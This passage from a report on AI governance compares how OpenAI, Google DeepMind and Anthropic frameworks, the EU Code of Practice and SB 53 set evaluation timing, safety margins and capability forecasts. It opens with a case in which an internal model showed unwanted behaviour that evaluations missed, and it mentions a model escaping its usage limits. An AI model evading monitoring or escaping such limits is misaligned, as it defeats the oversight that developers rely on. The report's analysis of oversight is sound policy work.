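A developer can also expand its use of a model in small steps. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. They paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This worked without anyone foreseeing the problem because few people were using the model and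 its use was monitored. It would not have worked if the first serious mistake had caused great harm, or if the model had been able to escape the limits on its use.

### What companies and the law require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models at the High level. Models at the Critical level also need them during development. The framework ties evaluations mainly to planned releases and substantial jumps in capability, and drops the 2023 rule about testing at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as a long-term aim and was still working on a framework to codify the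 practice.

Google DeepMind has also moved away from a fixed evaluation interval. In version 2.0 of its framework, it promised to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, as well as any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. In the September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) kept its early-warning tests, added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and said that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these levels but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

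The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is more specific about timing and uncertainty than either company's framework. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations during a model's life, at trigger points they choose themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. They also define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a set of probabilities, but signatories must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

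The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

SB 53 is less demanding on these points. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must review it every year. They must report on their assessments before releasing a new frontier model. They also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law does not specify an evaluation interval, a safety buffer or a forecast. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices meet both sets of rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers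 for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Framework | When to evaluate | Margin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much riskier models | No figure | An expected doubling of progress counts towards one threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Planned releases and large jumps in capability | No figure | No duty to publish one |
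| Google DeepMind, 2025 wording | Regularly, and after exceptional jumps | Alert before the critical level, no figure | Implied by the alert |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release and at trigger points the developer chooses | Required, but the developer sets its size | Estimated time of reaching a higher risk tier |
| SB 53 | Before release, with summaries on internal use every 3 months by default | None | None |

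The Code comes closest to covering an unforeseen break, because its margin must allow for change after the assessment. But developers setting the margin are also supposed to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. After a long smooth stretch of the curve, that record will support a small margin, even if the next model lies beyond a break.
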